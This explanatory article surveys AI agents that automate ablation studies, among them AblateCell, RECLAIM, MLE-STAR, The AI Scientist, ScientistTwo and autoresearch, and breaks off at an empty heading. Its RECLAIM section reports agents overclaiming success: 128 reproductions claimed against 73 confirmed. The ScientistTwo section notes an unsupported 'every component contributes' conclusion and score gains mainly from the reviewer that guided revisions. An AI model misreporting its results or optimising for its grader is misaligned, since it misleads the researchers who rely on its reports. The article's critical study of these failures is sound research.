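Once someone has chosen an ablation, the variant still has to be written as a program that runs and tests what its label describes. AblationMage, a 2025 prototype by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, leaves this to a language model, which reads the annotated code and returns one script with all the trials and plots. If the script crashes, AblationMage sends the model the error message and asks for a repair.

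### When a removal forces a second change

AblationMage prompts the model to remove the marked component while keeping the code "runnable and correct". It is easy to check that the code runs, but harder to check that it is still the right ablation, because many components can't be removed without putting something else in their place.

Removing the second convolutional layer from the image classifier meant that the third no longer fitted, and the repair halved the number of weights in the third. Removing the second layer of the emergency-triage network has the opposite effect. The network's first four graph layers describe each patient with 64, 32, 16 and 8 numbers in turn. Without the second layer, the third receives 64 numbers instead of 32, so the model's code doubled that layer's weight count. Any change in accuracy then reflects both the missing layer and the resized one.

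The triage study happens to include a way to measure the effect of such a repair. Removing the second, third and fourth layers leaves a first layer that outputs 64 numbers and a last layer that takes 8. The study's design includes two repairs, shrinking the first layer's output to 8 and widening the last layer's input to 64. If the two versions score about the same, the repair probably matters little. If they differ, testing only one would have given a misleading estimate of what the missing layers contributed. A programmer can also put a plain linear layer in the gap, which leaves the neighbouring layers unchanged but means the missing layers are replaced rather than simply removed.

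AblationMage ran into fewer problems when nothing downstream depended on the removed part. Its script for dropping columns from the particle-collision table worked the first time. The triage script needed two follow-up calls, one for a missing import and one for faulty plotting code, but neither error affected the trials. Sheikholeslami and colleagues still advise users to check that the generated code matches the intended experiments, and suggest automatic code analysis to catch common errors before a run.

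Newer systems try to screen out extra changes. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a pipeline in which a separate agent rejects proposed ablations that change more than one thing. It reviews the plan before another agent writes the code, so if debugging forces a second change, the coding agent would have to catch it later, when verifying the result.

### How AblateCell prepares its variants

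*AblateCell* (April 2026) uses agents for nearly the whole job. It works on "virtual cell" software, which predicts how switching genes off or otherwise disturbing them will change a cell's gene activity. Its test cases were the public repositories for CPA, BioLORD and GEARS. CPA and BioLORD learn separate internal representations of the different influences on a cell, while GEARS uses a graph of relationships between genes.

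The system first reproduces the published baseline. A planning agent reads the repository's scripts and settings and divides the work into loading data, training and prediction. A coding agent carries out the plan in an isolated software container, editing the code until the official evaluation runs. The researchers count a baseline as reproduced if its main scores fall within 5% of the published ones.

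Next, an agent extracts the method's components from the paper and looks for the matching code. It can consult a knowledge base that the researchers built beforehand from papers and software in the field. The three repositories yielded 36 components, of which AblateCell could switch off 24, rescale 9 and replace 3. The researchers deleted two or three unsuitable candidates, such as logging functions, by hand for each repository.

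AblateCell then gives each variant its own Git worktree, a separate working folder that shares the repository's version history. Every variant starts from the same saved version of the code, and edits to one can't affect another. The coding agent makes the change, trains the altered model and records its scores. AblateCell compares each variant with the full model, without building the dependency-aware controls that DAGLoop uses.

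### The bandit rule

Training every variant would cost too much, so AblateCell treats the choice of the next run as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best so far. Here each component is a machine, or "arm", and each ablation run is a play. The rule selects the component a with the highest value of

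μ(a) + β √( ln(T + 1) / n(a) ),

where μ(a) is the average reward from that component's runs so far, n(a) is their number, and T is the total number of runs on all components. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a component gets more runs. AblateCell sets β to 2, raises it by half in the early rounds to encourage exploration, and halves it near the end. Components without any runs go first, in an order that depends on prior knowledge of the field.

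The reward for running variant x is

r(x) = |f(C) − f(x)| − λ · cost(x),

where f(C) is the full model's score, f(x) is the variant's score, cost(x) is the computing time in GPU-hours, and λ is 0.01. A variant therefore earns a high reward if it changes the score a lot in either direction without costing much. After each run the system updates the component's average, and after each round another agent interprets the results. The standard settings allow five rounds of up to five variants.

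The published average rewards for CPA illustrate the rule. Suppose 20 runs have finished, including four on the reconstruction loss, with an average reward of 5.75, and two on the encoder network, with an average of 2.00. With β at 2, the bonuses are 1.74 and 2.47, giving totals of 7.49 and 4.47. The reconstruction loss gets the next run even though it has already had twice as many runs as the encoder network.

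But these rewards can't come from the formula as stated. The paper's main score is Pearson correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, so no reward could exceed 2, and the largest change the paper reports for any component is 0.09. The scale of the rewards matters because the bonus doesn't adjust to it. If the rewards were changes in correlation, at most 0.009 for the reconstruction loss and 0.007 for the encoder, the bonuses would determine the choice and the rule would pick the encoder. It would then mostly pick whichever component had the fewest runs. The cost term would also be large, since one GPU-hour would cancel a change of 0.01, and only 4 of the 18 components in the results table reached a change of that size.

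As published, the rule selects one component per round and takes untested ones first, so five rounds would cover at most five components and might never use the formula. Yet AblateCell tested seven components of CPA and ten of GEARS. Perhaps the language model that writes the variants also chose among components, since it is instructed to balance new ones against promising ones. If so, the good choices are partly due to the language model.

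### Results on three repositories

*AblateCell* compares the system with two general coding agents and six human experts, three in computational biology and three doctoral students in machine learning. The table gives end-to-end success rates as percentages, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the success rates for reproduction and ablation. A task counted as a success if it finished without anyone stepping in.

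| | BioLORD | GEARS | CPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AblateCell | 92.0 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 88.9 |
| Human experts | 80.4 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 59.0 |
| RepoMaster | 66.7 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 0.0 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 9.7 |

The experts had two hours per task, not counting training time, and five debugging attempts per experiment. They could consult the repository but no outside documentation, whereas AblateCell had its knowledge base. Without the knowledge base, AblateCell's success rate fell to 70.2%, only 11 percentage points above the experts' rate. The comparison suggests that the system is quick and persistent, but it doesn't show how experts would do with a normal working week and access to the literature.

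AblateCell also recovered 93.3% of the components that experts had placed in the top five for each repository, equivalent to 14 out of 15. When the researchers replaced the bandit with random selection, recovery fell to 53.3%, while the success rate stayed at 88.1%. The bandit therefore helped AblateCell choose the right components but had almost no effect on whether the runs worked. Drawing five components at random from each repository's list would recover about 44% of the experts' top fives on average, so AblateCell without the bandit did little better than chance.

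Removing the worktrees changed neither figure, but the typical time per task rose from 45 to 79 minutes because the system could no longer run several variants at once.

### What counts as a critical component

The 93.3% depends on an answer key from three experts per repository, who ranked the components after reviewing the ablation results. Noise that made a component look important in those results could have misled the experts and AblateCell in the same way. The experts didn't design AblateCell and didn't know which system had proposed each ablation, which guards against favouritism but not against this problem. Pairs of experts agreed on 82.7% of their top fives, so the lower places were partly a matter of opinion.

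*AblateCell* also defines a component as critical if removing it changes the main score by at least 5%. Only one of the 18 components in the results table meets this threshold on correlation. It is an embedding in BioLORD that captures unlabelled differences between cells, and removing it lowered correlation by 12%. Seven components meet the threshold on mean squared error, a secondary measure. No repository has five critical components in the table on either measure, so a top five has to include some with small measured effects.

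GEARS shows how much the choice of measure matters. Bypassing the network that passes information between related perturbations raised the squared error by 89.7%, from 0.0044 to 0.0083, and the paper calls the network "overwhelmingly critical". But correlation fell by only about 1.2%, from 0.9875 to 0.9755, well short of the paper's threshold.

The two measures are consistent. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that predictions can account for, and it fell from 97.5% to 95.2%. The unexplained share therefore rose from 2.5% to 4.8%, nearly doubling, as the squared error did. Because the error was small to begin with, the overall fit changed little. The unexplained few per cent could still be what interests a biologist, since many genes probably respond very little to any one perturbation, but showing this would require a measure focused on the genes that do respond.

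Noise is also a problem because the reward uses the absolute size of a change. Suppose removing a component has no effect, and the measured differences vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of σ. Over many runs the signed differences average out to zero, but their absolute sizes average about 0.8σ, so a useless component still earns a reward. The results table is affected more because it gives the largest change for each component, which for a useless component would average 1.1σ after two runs and 1.7σ after seven. A large early result due to chance can therefore lead to more runs of that component, which can raise its maximum further.

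An ablation study could reduce this bias by repeating the same variant with several seeds and averaging the signed differences before taking the absolute value. AblateCell instructs the language model to avoid redundant variants, which discourages such repeats. Different mutations of one component are worth trying, but the spread of their results mixes noise with real differences between the mutations.

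Readers can't tell from the published statistics how large the noise was. The standard deviation of the reward is 18% of the mean for all 18 components, which would almost never happen with separate sets of measurements. The standard deviations look as if someone calculated them from the means. Two embedding dictionaries in CPA also have the same number of trials, mean and standard deviation but different confidence intervals.

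The rewards also do not match the reported effects. In GEARS, the part that combines perturbations had the highest average reward, 7.58, although the largest change from altering it was a 4.9% reduction in error. The part whose removal nearly doubled the error averaged 6.70. In BioLORD, two components whose worst scores were identical to four decimal places had rewards of 4.50 and 6.10.

The largest effects are probably real, since noise alone is unlikely to raise a model's error by 63% or 90%. The ranking of the smaller effects has much weaker support. All three repositories come from one narrow field for which the researchers had prepared a knowledge base, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere, for example on a language-model training program.

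### Why variants fail to run

About half of the failures analysed in *AblateCell* came from matching a paper's terms to the code. In BioLORD, the system tried to ablate the "decomposed latent space", which is spread across several functions. After ten attempts it had not modified any file, and it reported a failure. This was better than editing the wrong function, which would have produced a plausible but misleading score. A specification that linked each component to a file and function could prevent many of these failures.

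About 30% of the failures came from the software environment, including corrupted downloads of trained models and functions that newer library versions had dropped. The other 20% occurred when the altered code ran. Some removals in GEARS left tensors (arrays of numbers) with shapes that no longer matched, as had happened with AblationMage's image classifier a year earlier. Others left an empty graph that later code couldn't handle.

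Even a low failure rate can leave gaps in a study with many variants. AblateCell completed 92% of its ablation tasks. If each variant in a ten-variant study independently had that chance of success, all ten would succeed only 43% of the time. The missing results probably wouldn't be random either, because removing a part that many others depend on is more likely to crash the program.

### How reliably agents run research code

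Agents often failed at this kind of work on early benchmarks. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, in which an agent has to rewrite functions deleted from the code of four published papers and rerun the experiments. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. After debugging, 29.1% of runs worked again, but only 18.6% ended with correct code. EXP-Bench, from the same period, gave agents a research question, an outline of the method and some starter code, and required them to design the experiment too.

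*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It set one result to reproduce for each paper, with a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. The agents had to install the software, find the right experiment and manage their own computing time. One task was to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images using a particular method for tuning a vision-language model.

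The agents' success depended on what the authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents overall, reproduced 41% of the papers when the code, data and trained weights were all available, and 27% when it had to train the model. When it also had to write the code, it reproduced 12%, while Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate at 15%. The second case is closest to an ordinary ablation, in which the code exists but the altered model must be trained.

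Agents often got close to the published result in that group. Of the four agents, one at least partially reproduced 22 of the 33 papers and another 23. In 37 of the group's 132 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its score fell outside the tolerance. The program from such a run might still support an ablation, because an ablation compares a variant with the agent's own baseline, but a baseline far below the published score would be a poor place to start.

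These rates are probably well below what the strongest current models could reach. Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Stronger models averaged 76.4% from the raw code in the ReproBridge study, but on results that people had already reproduced. Nobody checked whether a person could reproduce the RECLAIM results on the same computers, so some misses may be due to hardware, random seeds or errors in the papers.

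The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 runs the agent performed the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a different set of trained weights. The two stronger agents made the first two mistakes less often than the weaker pair, but were no better at choosing the right file. For seven papers, the released settings contradicted the paper, so even a careful agent had to decide which to trust.

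Agents ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs that the researchers classified. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they compared its results with a number in the paper before using much computing time. An agent writing ablations could similarly run the unmodified program first, then change as little of it as possible.

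More GPU time alone would probably not have helped much. Failed runs used 29% of their allowance on average. On the 12 papers with the largest allowances, the agents used about 6% of the time and succeeded in one run out of 48. An agent that stops this early in an ablation study could have used the remaining time to run extra seeds.

Agents also misjudged their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but an independent language model that examined their logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 confirmed. Three people graded the runs without seeing the grading model's scores and largely agreed with it (an F1 of 0.82 for successful reproductions).

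OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers agents that its own researchers use daily. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

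Coding agents' estimated success rates differ greatly between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Neither figure can be used directly as a success rate for ablations, because an automated ablation study needs both monitoring and coding, and most ablations require smaller edits than serving code does.

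People still often intervene in longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded had needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

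## Research systems that ablate their own methods

AblateCell ablates methods that people have already published. Other systems devise a method and then ablate it, either to decide what to change next or to justify the finished method to readers. Mistakes matter more in the second case, because no later test checks the ablation and readers may simply believe it. When a system uses ablations to decide what to change, a faulty one can send the search to the wrong part of a program and waste computing time, but the system still keeps a change only if it raises the score.

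### Finding the code most worth refining

MLE-STAR, an agent from Google, uses ablation as a guide. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, tested it on past Kaggle competitions, in which entrants try to make the best predictions from a given dataset. The agent searches the web for four suitable models and merges the most promising into one working program. It then repeats this cycle four times:

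1. One agent writes a script that changes or disables two or three parts of the program and measures the effect on a validation set. It sees summaries of earlier ablations and has instructions to try other parts.
2. A second agent summarises the results.
3. A third agent picks the block of code whose alteration changed the score most, preferring blocks that the system has not yet worked on, and drafts a plan to improve it.
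4. A coding agent rewrites only that block and scores the new program. A planner reads the earlier plans and their scores and proposes another, until the system has tried four.
5. The best of the four new programs replaces the current one if it scores higher.

The cycle keeps the agent working on one part of the program for several attempts, whereas earlier agents tended to rewrite everything at once. But the ablations take a lot of compute. If each script trains the unaltered program and two or three variants, the four cycles use 12 to 16 training runs for ablation and 16 for refinement.

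The ablations can also be rough. Nam and colleagues print a log from Spaceship Titanic, a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship vanished. The baseline classified 81.96% of the validation passengers correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.02% without rescaling the numeric columns and to 78.86% without one-hot encoding (which turns each category into a yes-or-no column), but stayed at 81.96% without filling in missing values. In its summary, the agent ranked encoding first and scaling second, and reported no significant effect from filling in missing values.

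The log gives reasons to doubt all three results. The variant without encoding had 7 input columns instead of 26, so it apparently dropped the categorical data. The model was LightGBM, whose decision trees depend on the order of the values in a column, so rescaling should barely matter, and the drop amounts to only 13 of about 1,390 passengers. The third variant matched the baseline to the last printed digit and had the same number of columns and the same value ranges, so the script may never have removed the step. The ranking was still reasonable guidance because the categorical data clearly mattered, but it would have been poor evidence in a paper.

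Even an accurate ablation measures only what a block contributes now, not how much it could improve. A block whose removal lowers the score by ten points may already be as good as it can get, while a badly written block may contribute nothing and have the most room for improvement.

Nam and colleagues ran MLE-STAR three times on each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it earned a medal in 63.6% of attempts, including gold in 36.4%. They mainly compare it with AIDE, an earlier agent that earned medals in 25.8% of attempts but ran on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. With that model, MLE-STAR earned medals in 43.9% of attempts.

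The better model added about 20 points, slightly more than switching from AIDE to MLE-STAR did. Several generations of models have come out since, so the 2025 score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites MARS, a newer agent for the same kind of engineering, and describes a more ambitious system that tries to improve on published research.

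None of the MLE-STAR experiments removed the ablation step. Most of the improvement came in the first refinement cycles, which Nam and colleagues suggest is because ablation finds the most influential code blocks first. But most searches improve fastest at the start, while easy gains remain, so the early improvement may not be due to ablation. A fair test would choose blocks at random and use the training runs saved by skipping ablation for more refinements.

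### Ablation as the last stage of a project

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, writes complete research papers and uses ablation to support the papers' claims. *Nature* published an account of the project in 2026. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs experiments in four stages. It builds a minimal prototype of its idea, tunes settings such as the learning rate to get a solid baseline, carries out the main experiments, and then runs ablations.

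In each stage, the system grows a tree of programs, each of which repairs or alters an earlier one. At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best program, and the next stage starts from it. The system also reruns the chosen program with other seeds to calculate means and standard deviations. In the last stage, new branches remove or change parts of the program from the third stage. The system keeps a list of the ablations it has already tried so that it can avoid repeating them.

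The system then summarises the baseline, main and ablation experiments and uses the summaries to draw the paper's figures. It sends nothing back to the third stage, so if an ablation shows that a component is useless, the paper can report this but the component stays in the method.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed with the organisers. The other two did not score high enough. People had chosen the three ideas from about forty and, for each idea, picked the best of several complete papers, so the result doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper. Workshops accept 60–80% of submissions,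 compared with 20–30% at the main conferences.

The accepted paper tested an extra loss term meant to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer arithmetic expressions, but the term did not help. One reviewer praised the ablations for "revealing why the regularisation term does not work as expected", but misunderstood which component they tested. The reviewer thought the term acted on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the expression, while the code applied it to the input embeddings. The paper's description was unclear on this point.

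Yamada and colleagues also found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Comparing versions with and without the term could not reveal this, because both had the same overlap. The overlap could also have hidden a real benefit, since a term meant to help with unfamiliar expressions would help less on a test with many familiar ones. Outside researchers have audited The AI Scientist for other methodological faults.

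Yamada and colleagues did not compare the system with a version that lacked the ablation stage, and three submissions would have been too few to detect a difference. The system's successor, The Agentic Scientist, also builds its ablations after collecting the main results. Lange and colleagues report that its reliability depends on both the underlying model and how the agents are coordinated, but this finding concerns coordination as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of ablating the method.

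### A critic that can send the method back

ScientistTwo, released by Google researchers in September 2026, uses ablation both to revise a method and to justify it. The system starts from a published paper and its code, lists the method's limitations and proposes ways to overcome them. It tests two ideas per round for up to four rounds, trying each on part of the benchmark and then running the promising ones in full. It then runs an ablation loop on the best idea.

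A planner writes a set of ablations, and a coding agent alters the working program to run them. A critic reads the results and answers the question "Is the component breakdown clean?" If the answer is yes, the method goes on to the writing stage. Otherwise, an engineering agent revises the method to address the criticism and reruns the benchmark. The revision replaces the old version only if another agent judges its results better, and the system then ablates the new version too. In the published experiments, the system could revise each method only once.

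Nam and colleagues give the example of Procrustes-DS, a method for spotting images that belong to none of the classes a classifier knows. It builds on a published method called X-Maha, which combines information from all the layers of an image network. ScientistTwo's first design had five new components, and the ablations found fault with every one:

- The new layer weights were almost equal, so they had little effect.
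- Aligning the layers with one another (the "Procrustes" step) improved the result by 0.01 percentage points.
- A component that adjusted the weights for each image lowered AUROC, a measure of how well the method separates familiar from unfamiliar images, from 96.83% to 88.02% on a difficult test set.
- A statistical estimate failed badly at its default settings.
- The "DS" step, which combined two sources of evidence, turned out to be equivalent to adding them up.

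The engineering agent replaced, rebuilt or removed all five. The method kept its name, although neither of the steps it was named after remained. The appendix includes this ablation of the redesigned version. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of true cases, so lower is better.

| Version | Average FPR95, six image sets | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| X-Maha, rerun | 4.17% | 22.30% |
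| New layer weights and distance measure | 4.28% | 14.94% |
| The same, plus the classifier's confidence | 4.48% | 12.47% |
| The same, plus a penalty for very unusual images (full method) | 2.17% | 12.61% |

ScientistTwo's report concludes from this table that "every component contributes", but neither the CIFAR-10 column nor the average shows a gain from every component. The first two additions help on CIFAR-10 but make the average slightly worse. The last one cuts the average error by just over half but makes CIFAR-10 slightly worse. The table adds components in a single order, so it doesn't show whether the full method needs the confidence term. In a separate ablation, the full method with X-Maha's original layer weights averaged 2.46%, so the new weights account for only 0.29 of the 2.00-point improvement.

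The two uses of ablation also conflict here, because the system used the same test images to choose the components and then to show that they work. The critic objected to the first design partly because of its results on CIFAR-10, and the redesigned method gained most on that dataset. An independent check would require images that played no part in the redesign.

### Results and reviews

ScientistTwo improved on 86 of 107 published methods, by an average of 25.2%. The median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raise the average. The average also excludes the 21 failures, and counting them as zero would lower it to about 20%. Percentage gains also depend heavily on the measure. Compared with X-Maha's published results, Procrustes-DS lowers FPR95 from 3.76% to 2.17%, a relative improvement of 42%, but raises AUROC from 99.30% to 99.56%, a relative improvement of 0.3%.

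Two automated reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10. ScientistTwo uses feedback from one of them, ScholarPeer, to revise its drafts, and runs extra experiments in response to criticism. ScientistTwo gets no feedback from the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The table gives average scores, with acceptance rates in brackets, for papers that started from ICML 2026 spotlights and for the spotlight papers themselves.

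| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 (46.9%) | 5.6 (49.0%) |
| After one round of revision | 6.9 (79.6%) | 5.8 (73.5%) |
| After two rounds | 7.6 (93.9%) | 5.7 (69.4%) |
| Human-written spotlight papers | 6.9 (79.7%) | 6.1 (96.9%) |

The first round of revision raised both scores, so it probably improved the papers. The second raised only the score from the reviewer guiding the revisions. ScientistTwo's final papers score higher than the human ones with that reviewer and lower with the other. Both reviewers may also be harsher than people are on some work. They gave The AI Scientist-v2's three public papers average scores of 2.0 and 2.5 and rejected all of them.

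Nine human experts also rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers. Ablations scored highest of any aspect, at 4.3 out of 5. The experts slightly preferred them to the ablations in the human-written papers, and rated the two sets of papers equal overall. But a reader can judge an ablation only from the paper's description, and an automated audit before a final correction step found that the method section matched the code in only 38 of 49 papers.

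Nam and colleagues tested several parts of ScientistTwo, including the revision rounds, but never removed the ablation loop. They note that even its first drafts scored higher than papers by ScientistOne, an earlier system, and credit this to all the research stages before writing, including ablation. DAGLoop's evaluation similarly never removes the dependency graph. Cost may be one reason, since ScientistTwo spends about $3,765 and two and a half days on each paper, but most of that goes to work outside the ablation loop. A cheaper test would be to save each method just before the loop, continue from there with and without the loop, and compare the two final methods on data the system had not used.

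### What a demand for clean results selects

Asking which components produce a gain can improve a method. In one case, ScientistTwo had added several elaborate geometric components to a search algorithm, and the critic cut them back to the one smoothness penalty that produced the gain. In another case, a new network for medical signals beat the published one on five of six measures, but the critic traced the gain to two standard training techniques, averaging the weights over time and softening the target labels. The system rejected this method as a contribution, according to the appendix, although the loop's formal description allows only acceptance or revision.

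The critic was right not to credit the new network, and Lipton and Steinhardt had asked human authors for this kind of care. But ScientistTwo then counted the project as a failure. It is useful to know that ordinary training techniques can beat the published result, just as it was useful to learn that a well-tuned LSTM beat newer designs. A system that writes papers only about new mechanisms will tend to leave such findings out.

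An ablation table can also fail to show a separate benefit for each component because the components interact, and a critic that looks for separate benefits may treat this as a defect. ScientistTwo has some protection against removing useful components, since a revision must beat the old version, but less against a table in which every component appears to help by chance. If four components do nothing and noise is equally likely to push each result up or down, all four will appear to help in one table out of sixteen.

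The critic can also let unnecessary parts through. DynaSpec-RAG, another of ScientistTwo's methods, corrects a forecast by looking up similar stretches of past data. Its paper describes the method's "central lever" as an adaptive gate that decides how far to trust that data at each moment. In the appendix, a fixed gate achieves 94% of the full gate's reduction in squared error, though less of its much smaller reduction in absolute error. Plain averaging of the retrieved examples does as well as learned weights, with a squared error of 0.1891 for both. Applying the correction at a fixed half strength gives 0.1890, compared with 0.1892 for a strength calibrated on each dataset. The appendix tests these three simplifications only one at a time, so it remains unclear whether the method needs any of the more complicated parts.

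## What large automated runs of variations have found

The findings from runs of thousands of variants fall into four kinds. The first three correspond to the achievements that AI Engineer's guide distinguishes. *Better settings* are any changes, including small changes to the code, that raise one program's score. The second kind is an *explanation*, and the third is a *new regularity*, which must be previously unreported and hold across several tasks, datasets or model sizes. The fourth kind is *confirmation of a known result*, for example that an established technique works in one more program. So far, agents have mostly found better settings.

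### 250,000 training runs without a language model

Researchers ran variations on a large scale before agents could write the code. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. "On-policy" methods learn from actions chosen by the current version of the program, called its *policy*. Implementations contain dozens of details that papers barely mention, so when two methods are compared, the difference in results may come from these details rather than the methods themselves.

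The researchers collected common choices from papers and popular software and wrote a single program that offered more than 50 of them as options. Whenever they faced a decision they couldn't clearly justify, they made it an option too. They then set the options to match an established version of PPO, a widely used method, and checked that the program scored about as well as the PPO paper reported. They trained more than 250,000 policies to control five simulated bodies, ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid.

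Even that many runs can't cover the possibilities, since 50 yes-or-no choices allow about a million billion combinations. Most random combinations also produce agents that learn nothing, because one bad setting can prevent learning. The researchers therefore sorted the choices into eight groups whose members seemed likely to interact, such as those about the network's architecture. In each experiment they set one group's choices at random and kept the rest close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning rate in every group because it might interact with almost any other choice. They ran each configuration with three seeds, so each group had about 2,000 configurations per task if the runs were spread evenly.

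For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of scores among configurations that used it. This is roughly the best score to expect from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the option's group, so the options are compared after equal amounts of tuning.

Many of the results confirmed common practice. PPO's loss function did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. Rescaling the policy's observations was crucial on four tasks. The researchers recommend both, along with separate networks for choosing actions and for estimating future reward.

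Their most surprising finding was that policies learned faster if their first actions, before any training, were small and almost independent of what they observed. Papers rarely mentioned the policy's state at that point. Smaller starting weights in the policy network's last layer raised the humanoid's score by 66% on their own, and the researchers recommend making them 100 times smaller. The best initial spread of actions was the same on four of the five tasks. The finding counts as a new regularity, at least for simulated bodies and methods close to PPO.

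The study also found that one standard detail lowered performance at every threshold tested. This detail, which is in the original PPO code but not mentioned in the PPO paper, limits how far the estimates of future reward can move in one update.

Explanations were harder to find. Rescaling the estimates of future reward was crucial on two tasks and clearly harmful on another, and Andrychowicz and colleagues write that they aren't sure why it matters so much. Squeezing actions smoothly into the allowed range, instead of cutting them off at its limits, raised the score on one task by 30%. Smooth squeezing also makes the first actions smaller, which helped in the other experiments and may account for most of the gain. Comparing the two methods with first actions of equal size would test this.

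### Autoresearch

Andrychowicz and colleagues had to program every option in advance, whereas the agent in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, March 2026) writes its own variants. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent may not change it. The agent edits only the second, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The third is a page of plain English instructions that a person edits.

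Each run trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU. The evaluator measures the model's *bits per byte*, the average number of bits it would need to encode each byte of text kept out of training. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, and keeps only the changes that lower bits per byte.

Karpathy chose a single editable file so that a person could still review the changes. Every version trains for five minutes, which makes any two comparable even if the agent changes the size of the model. But a faster GPU gets through more training in that time, so the best version on one machine may not be the best on another.

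*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a two-day run in which an agent carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%.

Nanochat is Karpathy's project for training language models cheaply, and its *Leaderboard* tracks how long it takes to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes cut the time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Most of the saving came from training on about 8% less text.

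The gain is very unlikely to be noise. Karpathy had run the previous record-holding program seven times, with scores from 0.251 to 0.268, three of them below GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs of the new program averaged 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the old one. Judging by the spread of the seven earlier runs, that difference is nearly four standard errors. However, the leaderboard reports only the combined effect of the 20 changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes to the larger model or whether all of them are still necessary.

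### Tuning or research?

Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter article, lists the main kinds of change the agent kept. It adjusted scaling factors in the normalisation, added regularisation (a restraint on the weights) where it was missing, and tuned the attention, the optimiser and the starting weights. Garry's List reproduces a chart of a shorter run, in which an agent kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments. That agent improved the settings by halving the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step), adding a brief warm-up to the learning rate, and raising a constant used to encode word positions from 10,000 to 50,000.

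Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the methods researchers have used for years to tune models and design networks automatically. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that one such method, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet. But he wrote on Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", and that he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune".

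The two statements are compatible, since one is about what the loop can do and the other is about what it usually did. A reader in another Hacker News discussion asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimisation if both had the same number of five-minute runs. Bayesian optimisation is a tuning method that uses earlier scores to choose the next trial. The comparison would be a good test of whether the agent's knowledge of machine learning lets it use fewer experiments, but it would have to be limited to numerical settings because Bayesian optimisation can't write new code.

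For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project for training a small model quickly. This time the agent also wrote new parts for the network, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection, and training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. These changes went beyond adjusting settings, but they were inspired by existing work, so their success mainly confirmed that known ideas carry over to another program.

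An automated run can find a better setting for one model without finding a rule that applies to others. The agent in the 83-experiment run improved a small model trained for five minutes by halving the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled it from the same starting point for a 26-layer model and gained speed. The results are consistent because a smaller batch fits more training steps into five minutes, while larger models tend to train better with larger batches. Karpathy turned the relationship with model size into a rule that calculates the batch size from the number of layers, so it can be applied to models that nobody has trained yet.

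### Searching for combinations

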